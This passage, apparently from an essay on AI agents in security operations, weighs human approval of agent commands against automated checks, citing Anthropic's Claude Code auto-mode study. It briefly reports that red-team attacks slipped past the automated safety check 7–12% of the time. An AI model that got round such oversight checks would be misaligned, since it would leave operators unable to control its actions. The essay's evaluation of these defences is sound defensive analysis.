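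Another objection is that approval becomes a formality when there are many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code is a programming agent that by default asked users to approve commands before running them. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one request in which the researchers had substituted a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

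If analysts did no better than the testers, approval would add little. An agent that proposed the wrong action 10% of the time would still carry out a wrong one 8.6% of the time. But the testers were programming in a test environment and had less to lose than analysts on their own network. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most approvals with the automated check, and the study doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands. Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, got past the check 12% of the time at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

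According to the same announcement, users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that people still exercise judgment on larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. A SOC should therefore save approvals for rare and serious actions, such as disabling an administrator's account. For frequent actions, hard limits and planted errors are more dependable than asking someone to approve a hundred requests a night.

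### The human baseline and the small team

Organisations rarely measure how well their own analysts do. A gate that demands a 1% miss rate from an agent and nothing from people could keep a worse defence in place. The analysts in Bono's control group, for example, missed 21% of malicious emails. For containment, there seems to be no published figure for how often analysts approve a wrong action. Organisations can get a baseline for triage from silent running with staged attacks, and one for approval by planting errors.

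Matching the human average is not enough, because analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, while an agent may miss the same kind of attack every time. The team should compare the agent's results with the analysts' for each kind of attack and keep people on the kinds the agent handles worst.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer. A company with two security staff can't stage 300 varied attacks or run a blind audit, but it can buy the service from a provider that pools evidence from many customers. Sophos, for example, manages detection and response for more than 60,000 customers and closes more than half of its cases autonomously, according to PCQuest. If each customer suffered one attack a year, a provider of that size would have 3,000 attacks to learn from in 18 days. That is enough to test a claim of a 0.1% miss rate, as long as the provider had another way to find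 the attacks its agents missed. Buyers should ask for the miss rate and how the provider measured it.

Pooled results can't show how an agent handles one customer's peculiarities, such as the tunnelling service that students at the university often used. A small team could check this with 30 of its own past alerts. In its open letter, OpenAI also asks governments to fund cyber defence for essential services that lack staff or money. That funding could pay for shared sets of staged attacks as well as the tools.

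Without an agent, a small team may have nobody on duty between six in the evening and eight in the morning. $L$ is then higher because an attack can run all night, and $D$ is lower because few people need their laptops. An accounting firm in this position could reasonably let an agent isolate up to two laptops a night after much less testing than the table requires. At $2,000 per mistake, wrong isolations would cost the firm at most $4,000 a night, and somebody can release the laptops in the morning.
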